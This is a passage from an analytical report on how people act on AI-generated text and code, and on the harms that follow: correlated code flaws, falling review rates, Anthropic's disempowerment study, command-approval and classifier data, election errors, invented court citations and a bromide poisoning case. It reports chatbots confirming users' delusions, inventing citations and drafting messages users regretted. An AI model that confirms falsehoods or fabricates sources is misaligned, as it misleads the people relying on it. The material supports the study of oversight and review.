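Controlled tests provide clearer evidence that models repeat the same flaws. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model had characteristic flaws, many of which returned when the researchers reworded a request or asked for a different kind of application. Some visible features of a website often came with the same hidden flaw on the server. An attacker who could tell which model had built a site might therefore guess the site's weaknesses without seeing its code.

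Different models also share some flaws. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models each wrote the same three kinds of automation script. Only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model, but nine scripts are too few to generalise from.

This kind of correlation doesn't change the average number of flawed projects, but it makes the worst case much worse. Suppose that each of n projects has a probability p of containing a certain flaw, and that ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The variance in the number of flawed projects is

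n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If each of 1,000 projects has a 1% chance of having the flaw (invented figures), 10 will have it on average. If the projects are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so more than 20 flawed projects would be very unusual. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. If the correlation is perfect, there is a 99% chance that no project has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

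An attacker who finds a widely shared flaw can use the same method against every project that has it, though defenders can also search for the flaw everywhere once they know what it looks like. The outcome depends on who finds it first and how quickly the owners of hundreds of unrelated projects install a fix.

Human programmers make correlated mistakes too. In 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-launch program independently and found that their versions often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tested 48 AI-written versions on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification,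 which would also cause people to make mistakes.

Having three versions vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the chance of a fully correct program from 88% to 91%, less than half of the improvement that independent versions would have given. When all the versions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

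Someone who is unsure about a script gains more by asking a different model to write it than by asking the same one again. But two matching answers are weaker confirmation than they seem, because different models can make the same mistake. In an extreme example, five models all invented the same 104 package names.

### How much review catches

Human reviewers missed many bugs even before AI tools became common. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of code reviews missed bugs in changes that the reviewers approved.

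*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it goes into the program. By April 2026, the company had nearly reached its target and was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Human reviewers each handled about twice as many as before and increasingly approved them without comment. Automated reviewers checked more pull requests than people did.

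Public projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI pull requests, and it fell below 30% for "fleet operators", whose work showed more signs of automation. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI pull requests as they had on all pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests that showed no sign of AI.

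He and colleagues found that this didn't lead to an obvious rise in failures at the company, where the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the AI-written code was good enough to need less human attention, or automated review made up for the loss. Some flaws may also not have been found yet. Even if the rate stays flat, the number of faulty changes grows with the total number of changes.

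These two studies counted reviews, comments and later repairs, so they don't show what share of defects the reviewers removed. Tests on code with known flaws do measure this for automated review:

| Study | Reviewer | Flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot, when asked | Outdated or unspecified encryption | Fixed 13 of 14 |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot, when asked | No check of the server's name | Fixed 42% |
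| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot, when asked | Three missing protections in the Gmail programs | Mentioned none |
| *Broken by Default* | The model that wrote the code | Vulnerabilities confirmed by a theorem prover | Flagged 70 of 89 |
| *Broken by Default* | CodeQL | Vulnerabilities confirmed by a theorem prover | Flagged 0 of 90 |

The models in *Broken by Default* could detect most of the vulnerabilities in their own code when asked to look for them. Asking for a security review is therefore an easy way to improve the code, yet surprisingly few of the developers in the laboratory studies did it.

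In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested Copilot's review feature on code with known vulnerabilities. The feature often missed serious ones, such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. Most of its comments were about minor issues such as style and spelling.

Review therefore catches some kinds of flaw much more often than others. A model with an unwanted aim, such as writing weaker code for certain customers, would do the most damage through flaws that reviewers overlook, and the Gmail programs contain likely examples. All of the working programs lacked the same three protections, although the professionals who wrote them knew that someone would judge the security of their code. Copilot's own review didn't mention that these protections were missing.

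## Usage records and surveys on how often people act on AI output

In experiments, researchers choose what the AI writes and can usually see what participants do with it. Records of ordinary use come from people whose own relationships, jobs and computers are at stake, but most of these records end with the conversation. Surveys can cover what happened next, but only if people remember it and can tell that the AI contributed to it.

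McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. On Claude's consumer site, according to Anthropic, software development came up in about 40% of conversations during one week in December 2025, education and careers in 38%, and business and finance in 26%. One conversation can count under several topics. Health, relationships, and law and government each came up in less than about 8%. Most of the requests were therefore for work or study, and many were for code, but the clearest records of people acting on Claude's text and regretting it come from the less common personal topics.

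### Rating 1.5 million conversations

The topic figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic's own researchers that examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that people might be losing control of their own judgement. The researchers call a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Anthropic's example of the last is a job applicant who sends a cover letter exactly as Claude drafted it, although it stresses qualifications they aren't confident in and leaves out why they want the job.

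To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those where the problem rarely arises, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of potential, and checked for signs that the potential had been realized.

| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it became actual |
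|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

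These rates are approximate. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation as mild would pass it on everything except the severe cases. The first filter also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

For actions, "severe" describes how much of their life a user hands over to the AI, not how much damage any one action does. Someone who asks Claude for nothing except the message that ends a marriage might count only as moderate. The figure of one in 6,000 therefore leaves out some of the individual texts with the most serious consequences, and the moderate category probably includes many requests that harmed nobody.

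The study also can't show how carefully people check code before running it. Conversations about software had a near-zero rate of moderate or severe potential because running a script rarely involves anyone's personal values. The study wouldn't count a user who pastes an install command without reading it.

### Messages sent as written

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe action distortion potential in 13,172 conversations. Most often, Claude wrote a complete script or message and the user appeared to use it unchanged. In one group of conversations about dating, it supplied the exact wording, the emojis and the timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users took the text with little or no editing and soon returned for the next message. They had nearly always asked for this kind of help, and Anthropic stresses that Claude was doing what they asked rather than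 steering them.

In another group of about 50 conversations, users had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write, and then said they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues' summary includes the phrase "It wasn't me." Some of the recipients rejected or blocked the sender. A model wrote these summaries, with illustrative rather than exact quotations. The researchers noticed during development that such summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the wording.

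An outside reviewer would have had trouble catching these flaws. The messages may have been polite, grammatical and factually correct, and the only thing wrong with them was that the sender wouldn't have said them. Only the sender, who had asked Claude to do the thinking, could check for that.

About 50 other users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of their lives, which Claude had confirmed. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most of them still believed the story at the end of the conversation. Looking for users who express regret is therefore a poor way to find this kind of harm, because the people most thoroughly misled don't see anything to regret.

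The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fit that explanation. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential of any kind received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify those cases. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

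Training a model directly on such ratings therefore risks rewarding the behaviour, as OpenAI found when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues tested a more typical reward signal, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented prompts designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering.

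Among the conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Changes in the models could explain the increase, but so could equally changes in who was using Claude, what they felt comfortable telling it, or which conversations they chose to rate.

### Why a chat log rarely shows the outcome

In this study, "potential" means that the conversation made harm possible. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescription and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so the potential for disempowerment is high, but no harm follows if the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

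The researchers illustrate the scale by assuming a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At one in 6,000, about 16,700 of those conversations would involve a user handing over decisions across many areas of life:

100,000,000 / 6,000 ≈ 16,700

This estimate is not a count of harmed people, because some of the advice would be good, some users would ignore it, and one person might account for several conversations. It also assumes that Claude's rate applies to a chatbot whose users and answers could be quite different. On the same assumption, about 18,000 conversations a day would contain signs that someone had acted against their own values. That figure is close to 16,700 only by coincidence, since most of the 18,000 must come from the much larger group rated moderate.

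About 2% of all the moderate and severe cases showed signs that the person had acted. In the UK trial of personal advice, 75.6% of people said they had followed what the chatbot told them. The two figures are compatible because the trial asked everyone two or three weeks later and counted good advice as well as bad, whereas the log registers an action only if the user returns to the same conversation and mentions it. The log can't distinguish someone who sends the message, loses a friend and never opens the chat again from someone who closed the window and forgot about it. The researchers therefore treat their figures for actual harm as a lower bound.

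Usage records are also limited for health, because a patient who takes the wrong advice and ends up in hospital is unlikely to report back. About 5.6% of Claude's health conversations had moderate or severe potential of some kind, and about 0.34% contained signs that this potential had been realized. Opinion polls don't fill the gap. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans had low trust in AI and were divided about its effect on health care. But people in the experiments often followed assistants they rated as unreliable, so low trust is weak evidence that patients ignore the advice.

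### Approving commands

Coding assistants leave better records, because the decision to act happens inside the program. Claude Code isn't a text-only system, but in its manual mode it shows the user a command and waits for permission before running it. The user is in much the same position as someone reading a command in a chat window, except that approving takes less effort than copying and pasting.

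Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if 99% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently read some of what it writes, though they may reject a plan only because they want the work done another way.

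In a study funded by Anthropic, 1,053 professional testers worked through a coding session and approved or refused commands as they came up. At one point the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of all requests, so after 50 requests the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

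The earlier example counted 6,000 flawed acts by assuming that review misses half of all flaws, but the count rises to about 10,400 if review misses 86.4%, as the testers did. Someone who pastes one command a week from a chatbot is probably more like a tester at the start of a session than one who has clicked "approve" fifty times. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and people may check a command more carefully when it could delete their own files.

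Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic mode, in which a separate classifier (a program that sorts commands into acceptable and unacceptable) reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic also re-examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones. The testers' result is stronger evidence than this comparison, because users in the real sessions had chosen their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

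Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off, and about 48% of active command-line users had set up a rule that allowed almost any command. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Gwern had predicted that people would drop the human approval step because it was slow. According to Anthropic's figures, they also lost little protection by dropping it, at least against commands a classifier can recognise. The same kind of classifier could check commands that people paste from a chat with an AI that can't run anything itself.

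### What engineering leaders report

Surveys of software companies cover what happens after code goes live, which chat logs and approval rates don't record. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a poll of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Of these, 81% said that in the previous six months their organisation had suffered an outage or other incident in live software linked to its use of AI coding tools. The poll came from Undo, which sells debugging tools and benefits if companies believe that AI code is hard to debug.

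Even taken at face value, the 81% is a count of companies with at least one incident, and large companies change their software constantly. Suppose that each company made 1,000 changes with AI in those six months and that one change in 600 caused an incident (invented figures). The share of companies with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 1/600)^1000 ≈ 81%

So the result could hold even if AI code almost always works. It also lacks a comparison with human code, which presumably caused incidents at most of these companies too.

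Other vendors have published similar numbers. IT Brief UK reports that 82% of respondents to a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, had seen a failure linked to AI code within six months. *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*, from Qodo, which sells code review, is based on 500 engineers and managers in the United States. I would not count these as three independent confirmations, because their questions are much the same, they all lack the same comparison, and the companies behind them sell a remedy.

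Undo's figures on understanding are more relevant to whether readers check what they receive. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches live systems before their teams fully understand it. That is a manager's guess about what other people understand, and few engineers fully understand every part of a large, old program anyway. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) is more concrete, reporting that 62% of technology leaders said their teams confidently ship AI code without checking it line by line. Most respondents rated AI code above human code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents once it shipped. If both answers are accurate, reviewers tend to miss the kinds of flaws that AI code has.

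In a survey covered by LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026), 35% of teams wouldn't put their own AI-generated code into live use because they couldn't assess the risk. Here the restriction to text worked as its defenders hoped, because people received the output and declined to use it.

About 93% of leaders in Undo's survey also said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. This effect comes purely from advice, so it can occur even if a person wrote every line of the code. An engineer who believes the wrong explanation may repair the wrong part of the program while the real fault continues.

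### Voters and wrong deadlines

Elections are a rare case in which there is both a survey of how many people ask AI for information and a separate test of its answers. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections. The poll was run by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

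*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 closely fought races. In the October results, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

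If everyone in AP-NORC's 12% asked one question and had the average chance of a misleading answer, then

0.12 × 0.059 ≈ 0.7%

or about seven adults in every thousand, would have received one. The true figure could easily be half or double that. The 12% includes people who only planned to ask, the test counted answers rather than users, and far more people use ChatGPT than Claude. Someone who asks several questions has more chances to be misled. In the other direction, a wrong registration deadline does nothing to a voter who has already registered, and a voter can check a date on the state's election website in a minute or so. Neither source counted anybody who missed a vote because of a chatbot.

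Estimates of how many people use AI for election information and how often its answers are wrong both depend on definitions. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information, about twice AP-NORC's highest figure. "Election information" could cover anything from polling places to election results. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study that found nearly a third of AI answers about voting incomplete or outdated. This is a stricter standard than counting only wrong answers, because an answer can be incomplete without being wrong.

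Asking a chatbot whom to vote for doesn't necessarily mean obeying it. Tech Policy Press reports that nearly 5% of British voters had already used a chatbot to decide their vote before the local elections in May, and that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so in October 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, gave an AI the video of an hour-long school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. He based his choices on the answer, but he also checked them with friends who knew local politics better, and they agreed with his reasoning. A poll would count Rand the same way as a voter who followed the AI's answer without checking it.

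## Documented cases of harm from fixes, documents and personal advice

A well-documented case can show what the model wrote, who relied on it, who checked it and what happened next, which is more than a survey or a chat log can show. It is usually hardest to establish how much the text contributed to the outcome.

### Hurried fixes for real security flaws

Several large American computer systems failed within about a week in November 2026. In *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks*, Gatz (2026) lists failures at Apple, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency, and reports that none of the organisations blamed AI.

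Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested on November 17 that AI had played an indirect part in the recent outages. He argued that AI could now find security flaws in enormous numbers of systems, which pushed companies and agencies to install fixes quickly, often all at once, on systems that weren't built for so much change. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that his statement didn't identify the affected systems or establish a common cause. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Warner linked botched fixes to the NSA failure and the "banking outages".

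*The Washington Sun* reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes were to blame for US outages. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people who knew about the conversations. Stanciuc (2026), who discusses the report in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, had not verified it.

If Warner's office is right, the text that led to these outages consisted of lists of flaws for engineers to fix. The lists had become very long. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

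Such a list could lead to an outage even if every item on it were correct. Suppose one fix in 1,000 breaks something (an invented figure). A team that installs 170 fixes a month would expect a failure about every six months. At 1,400 fixes a month, it would expect one about every three weeks, even though each fix is as good as before. If the team also tests less because of the volume, and the failure rate doubles, it would expect nearly three failures a month. Banks don't install every Microsoft fix separately, so this only illustrates the effect of volume.

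The earlier formula for counting flawed acts counts only outputs that contain a flaw, so it would give a value of zero for this harm. Many of these AI systems can run programs as well as write text, but restricting them to text wouldn't reduce the harm much. An AI that could only read code and report problems in it would put engineers under much the same pressure.

Reviewers can also check the wrong thing. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a fix sees a recommendation but not the other systems that the fix will affect. An engineer in that position can correctly confirm that the flaw is real without knowing what the fix will break. Shah called this a failure of implementation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance agreed that staff lack the time to test every update, but he saw the disruption as a necessary phase, like closing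 a cracked bridge to repair it before it collapses.

Whether hurrying to install fixes is worthwhile depends partly on how many flaws attackers would use. *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that attackers had exploited just over 1,300 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities publicly documented in 2026. Engineers don't know which 1.3% to worry about, so they don't know which fixes they could take longer to test. Attackers might also exploit many more flaws if everyone patched more slowly.

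### Which outages fit the explanation

| Failure | The organisation's explanation | Reported link to AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's iCloud, November 10 | None given | None |
| Microsoft's email and office services, November 12 | An old defect that heavy traffic exposed | Microsoft denied any link to AI |
| US flights, November 13 | The installation of a new router | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | A software bug | Warner's office and unnamed sources |
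| The NSA's internal network, reported November 17 | Scheduled maintenance | Warner's office and unnamed sources |

The grounding of flights clearly had another cause. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install the router in Arkansas in October. He said they forced it through on November 13 despite a faulty fibre-optic line, which set off a flood of messages that made radar and communications unreliable at 17 control centres. L3Harris, the contractor, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Neither account involves AI or a security fix.

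Microsoft's failure is less straightforward because it did involve a fix. In ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026), a Microsoft executive traced the bug to a July fix for the servers that direct network traffic. The bug did no noticeable damage until November, when, according to Microsoft (2026), planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Neither account gives the purpose of the fix, so there is no reason to attribute it to AI. The case does show that a bad fix can go unnoticed for four months, which makes it hard to trace an outage back to whatever prompted the fix.

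Hurried patching is a plausible explanation for the outages at JPMorgan and the NSA, but it won't be established unless someone publishes technical findings that support it. JPMorgan's spokesman blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", as Amure (2026) reports in *'It is not cyber-related'*. This fits what Warner's office said, since a bad patch is a software bug, but the bug could also have had nothing to do with patches. The NSA's explanation is similarly ambiguous, because engineers often install fixes during scheduled maintenance. The head of the federal agency that regulates national banks called JPMorgan's outage an "isolated incident", and Kitson reports that the agency planned a thorough investigation.

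Alex Hanna and Decca Muldowney, critics of the AI industry, offer a different explanation in *Why is Everything Breaking?*. They suspect that companies have neglected old systems for years and lost the staff who understood them, and that pressure to be productive with AI has made this worse. They add that a company whose AI-written code had failed would have good reason not to admit it. Both their explanation and Warner's could be true, since a hurried fix is more likely to break a system that nobody fully understands. Bad updates also caused large outages before AI models were finding many flaws. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

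Most of the people affected by the JPMorgan outage had no part in the decision that caused it. The outage delayed payments through Zelle, a transfer service, for customers of other banks. Amure notes that Chase charges $34 for an overdraft and hadn't announced automatic refunds, so a customer who missed a payment because of the outage had to ask for the money back.

In some surveys, most engineering leaders report outages linked to AI-written code. Those outages are a different problem, because the code itself was faulty.

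### Court filings that cite invented cases

The link between AI text and harm is much clearer in court, where lawyers often admit what they did. Legal briefs cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and a language model asked for such decisions may invent some, with names, dates and quotations. These inventions are like hallucinated packages, but nobody can make a court decision real by registering its name.

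Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It contained 509 cases in early November 2025, according to *The New York Times*. Earlier that autumn, Charlotin said two or three new cases were arriving a day, up from about two a week before that spring. At two a day, the database would reach about 1,300 cases by December 2026. It covers many countries, and a large share of the filings came from people representing themselves.

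In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief that contained at least one invented citation. One of them had used three AI tools to produce an outline for the brief and sent it to colleagues at a second law firm, who used it without knowing that AI had helped to write it. Nobody at either firm looked up the citations before filing.

The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to deal with disputes over evidence. In a May 2025 order, Wilner found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the decisions didn't exist. When he asked about those two, the lawyers removed them and sent a new version that still contained at least half a dozen other AI errors. Wilner wrote that the authorities cited in the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he tried to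 read them. He had nearly relied on them in an order.

Wilner denied the plaintiff's request about the evidence and ordered the two firms to pay the other side about $31,100. The causal link is very strong, since the lawyer admitted using the tools and anyone can confirm that a cited decision doesn't exist. Looking up the citation was the simplest check available and it caught the error, but no one did it until the document reached its third set of readers.

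In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two court decisions that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order, which denied the wife's request to reopen the divorce. She appealed, and in June 2025 the state's Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeal judges suspected that AI had invented the citations but couldn't be sure, because the lawyer hadn't explained where they came from.

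Judges' own staff have made the same mistake. Two federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, withdrew error-filled orders in the summer of 2025. That October, they told Senator Chuck Grassley that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity for one order and an intern had used ChatGPT for the other, and that both drafts had gone out without the usual review.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

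In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the computer system that helps penalize unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations. The department paid about A$440,000 for the work and published the report that July.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book on a subject outside her field. He had never heard of the book, and it did not exist. He found about twenty errors in total, including other invented works and a made-up quotation from a court judgment about an earlier welfare scandal. The *Australian Financial Review* reported his findings in August.

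In October the department published a corrected version, which included a disclosure that Deloitte had used GPT-4o in part of the work. The reference list shrank from 141 entries to 127. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte didn't say publicly that the model had invented the references, but that is by far the most likely explanation.

The department said the corrections did not change the report's findings or recommendations. This is reassuring if Deloitte reached its conclusions by examining the system and only added the invented works afterwards. Rudge thought that readers couldn't trust recommendations built on such foundations. Even if the department was right, readers had a false idea of how much scholarship supported the report, and officials who never opened the reference list might have given its advice more weight as a result.

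The flawed document reached its readers, but nobody has shown that its errors led to a wrongful penalty or otherwise hurt anyone. The known damage is the cost of the work and some lost trust.

### Why later readers check less

Text from an AI system usually looks more reliable as people copy it into other documents. An outline in a chat window comes with a warning that the model can make mistakes. The same paragraphs carry a lawyer's signature in a brief and a judge's in a court order. Readers reasonably assume that the signer has checked the contents, because a signature is partly meant to save them from checking themselves.

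Later readers also see less of the evidence that something might be wrong. The lawyer who wrote the outline in *Lacey* knew it came from AI, but the lawyers who received it did not. Deloitte's client couldn't tell which sentences came from a consultant and which from GPT-4o. Checking therefore seems less necessary to later readers, even though an error has larger consequences by the time it reaches them.

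Suppose that three people read a document in turn, and that anyone who checks the citations catches 80% of the invented ones (all figures here are invented). The first reader has a 50% chance of checking, the second 25% and the third 10%. The chance that a given invented citation gets past all three is

(1 − 0.5 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.92 ≈ 44%

A single reader who always checked would let through only 20%, so three readers can be worse than one if each relies on the others.

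Courts have some protection against errors in AI-written documents because opposing lawyers look for mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find several decisions the other side had cited. The lawyer who used ChatGPT had asked it whether one of those decisions was real, and its reply was yes. Government reports have no opposing side to check them, so the errors in Deloitte's report came out only because an academic happened to know the field.

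### Veterans' contracts marked for cancellation

An institution can also accept a recommendation with little checking, especially when it arrives as a label in a list. In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, looked for contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer on the team, wrote a program that sent the text of contracts to a language model and asked whether each one was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it.

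Roberts, Coleman and Umansky (2025) obtained the program and its results for the news organisation ProPublica and described them in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*. The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, which is a few pages, and didn't properly define terms the model needed to identify which work was essential to medical care. The model also gave made-up values for some contracts. It listed more than a thousand at $34 million each, although some of these were worth about $35,000.

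The program labelled more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". Like a text-only system, it couldn't cancel anything itself. Lavingia gave the results to colleagues and told ProPublica that other people were supposed to review the list. VA employees said they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. The repeated $34 million figure should have been easy to notice, since a thousand contracts of that value would be worth $34 billion.

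By June 2025, ProPublica had found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled. They included maintenance for a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research, blood-sample analysis for another research project, and tools for measuring and improving nursing care. These were a little over 1% of the contracts on the list, so either the reviewers rejected most of the model's recommendations or the VA hadn't yet acted on them. The true number could also be higher, because VA officials had said they had ended nearly 600 contracts in total but hadn't provided a full list.

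It is harder to show that the program caused those cancellations. The VA was under strong pressure to cut spending and might have chosen some of the same contracts anyway. The department said it reviewed contracts carefully to protect services for veterans. ProPublica didn't identify a patient who was harmed, and a cancelled research contract might take years to affect anyone's treatment.

Lavingia accepted that the program had made mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output. But his colleagues received a list that looked finished, and people who receive a list don't necessarily see its maker's warnings. Officials can accept a label without doing any work, but to reject one they have to find out what the contract is for.

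### Bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented case of poisoning connected with a chatbot. A 60-year-old man came to a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water he was offered. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to leave, and the staff held him for psychiatric treatment.

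A hospital patient explained that he had worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and had decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common sedative, and a century ago doctors often saw patients it had made psychotic. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

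Bromide almost certainly made him ill. His symptoms matched its known effects, the blood test was unambiguous, and he got better after he stopped taking it. ChatGPT's role is less certain, because the doctors never saw the conversation and relied on his recollection, which he gave after a period of psychosis. They guessed from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

When the doctors asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This was only one answer, and the man's question may have been different. The doctors thought he had probably read about swapping chloride for bromide for another purpose, such as cleaning.

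If so, the chatbot's answer may have been true, since bromide can replace chloride in some chemical products. The answer became dangerous only when someone applied it to food. A doctor would almost certainly have asked what the substitute was for. As in the medical trials, the outcome depended heavily on what the user left out and what the chatbot didn't ask.

No one reviewed the plan. He had studied nutrition at college, which may have given him the confidence to experiment on himself. He followed it exactly for three months and met no difficulty that made him reconsider.

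### A death before the courts

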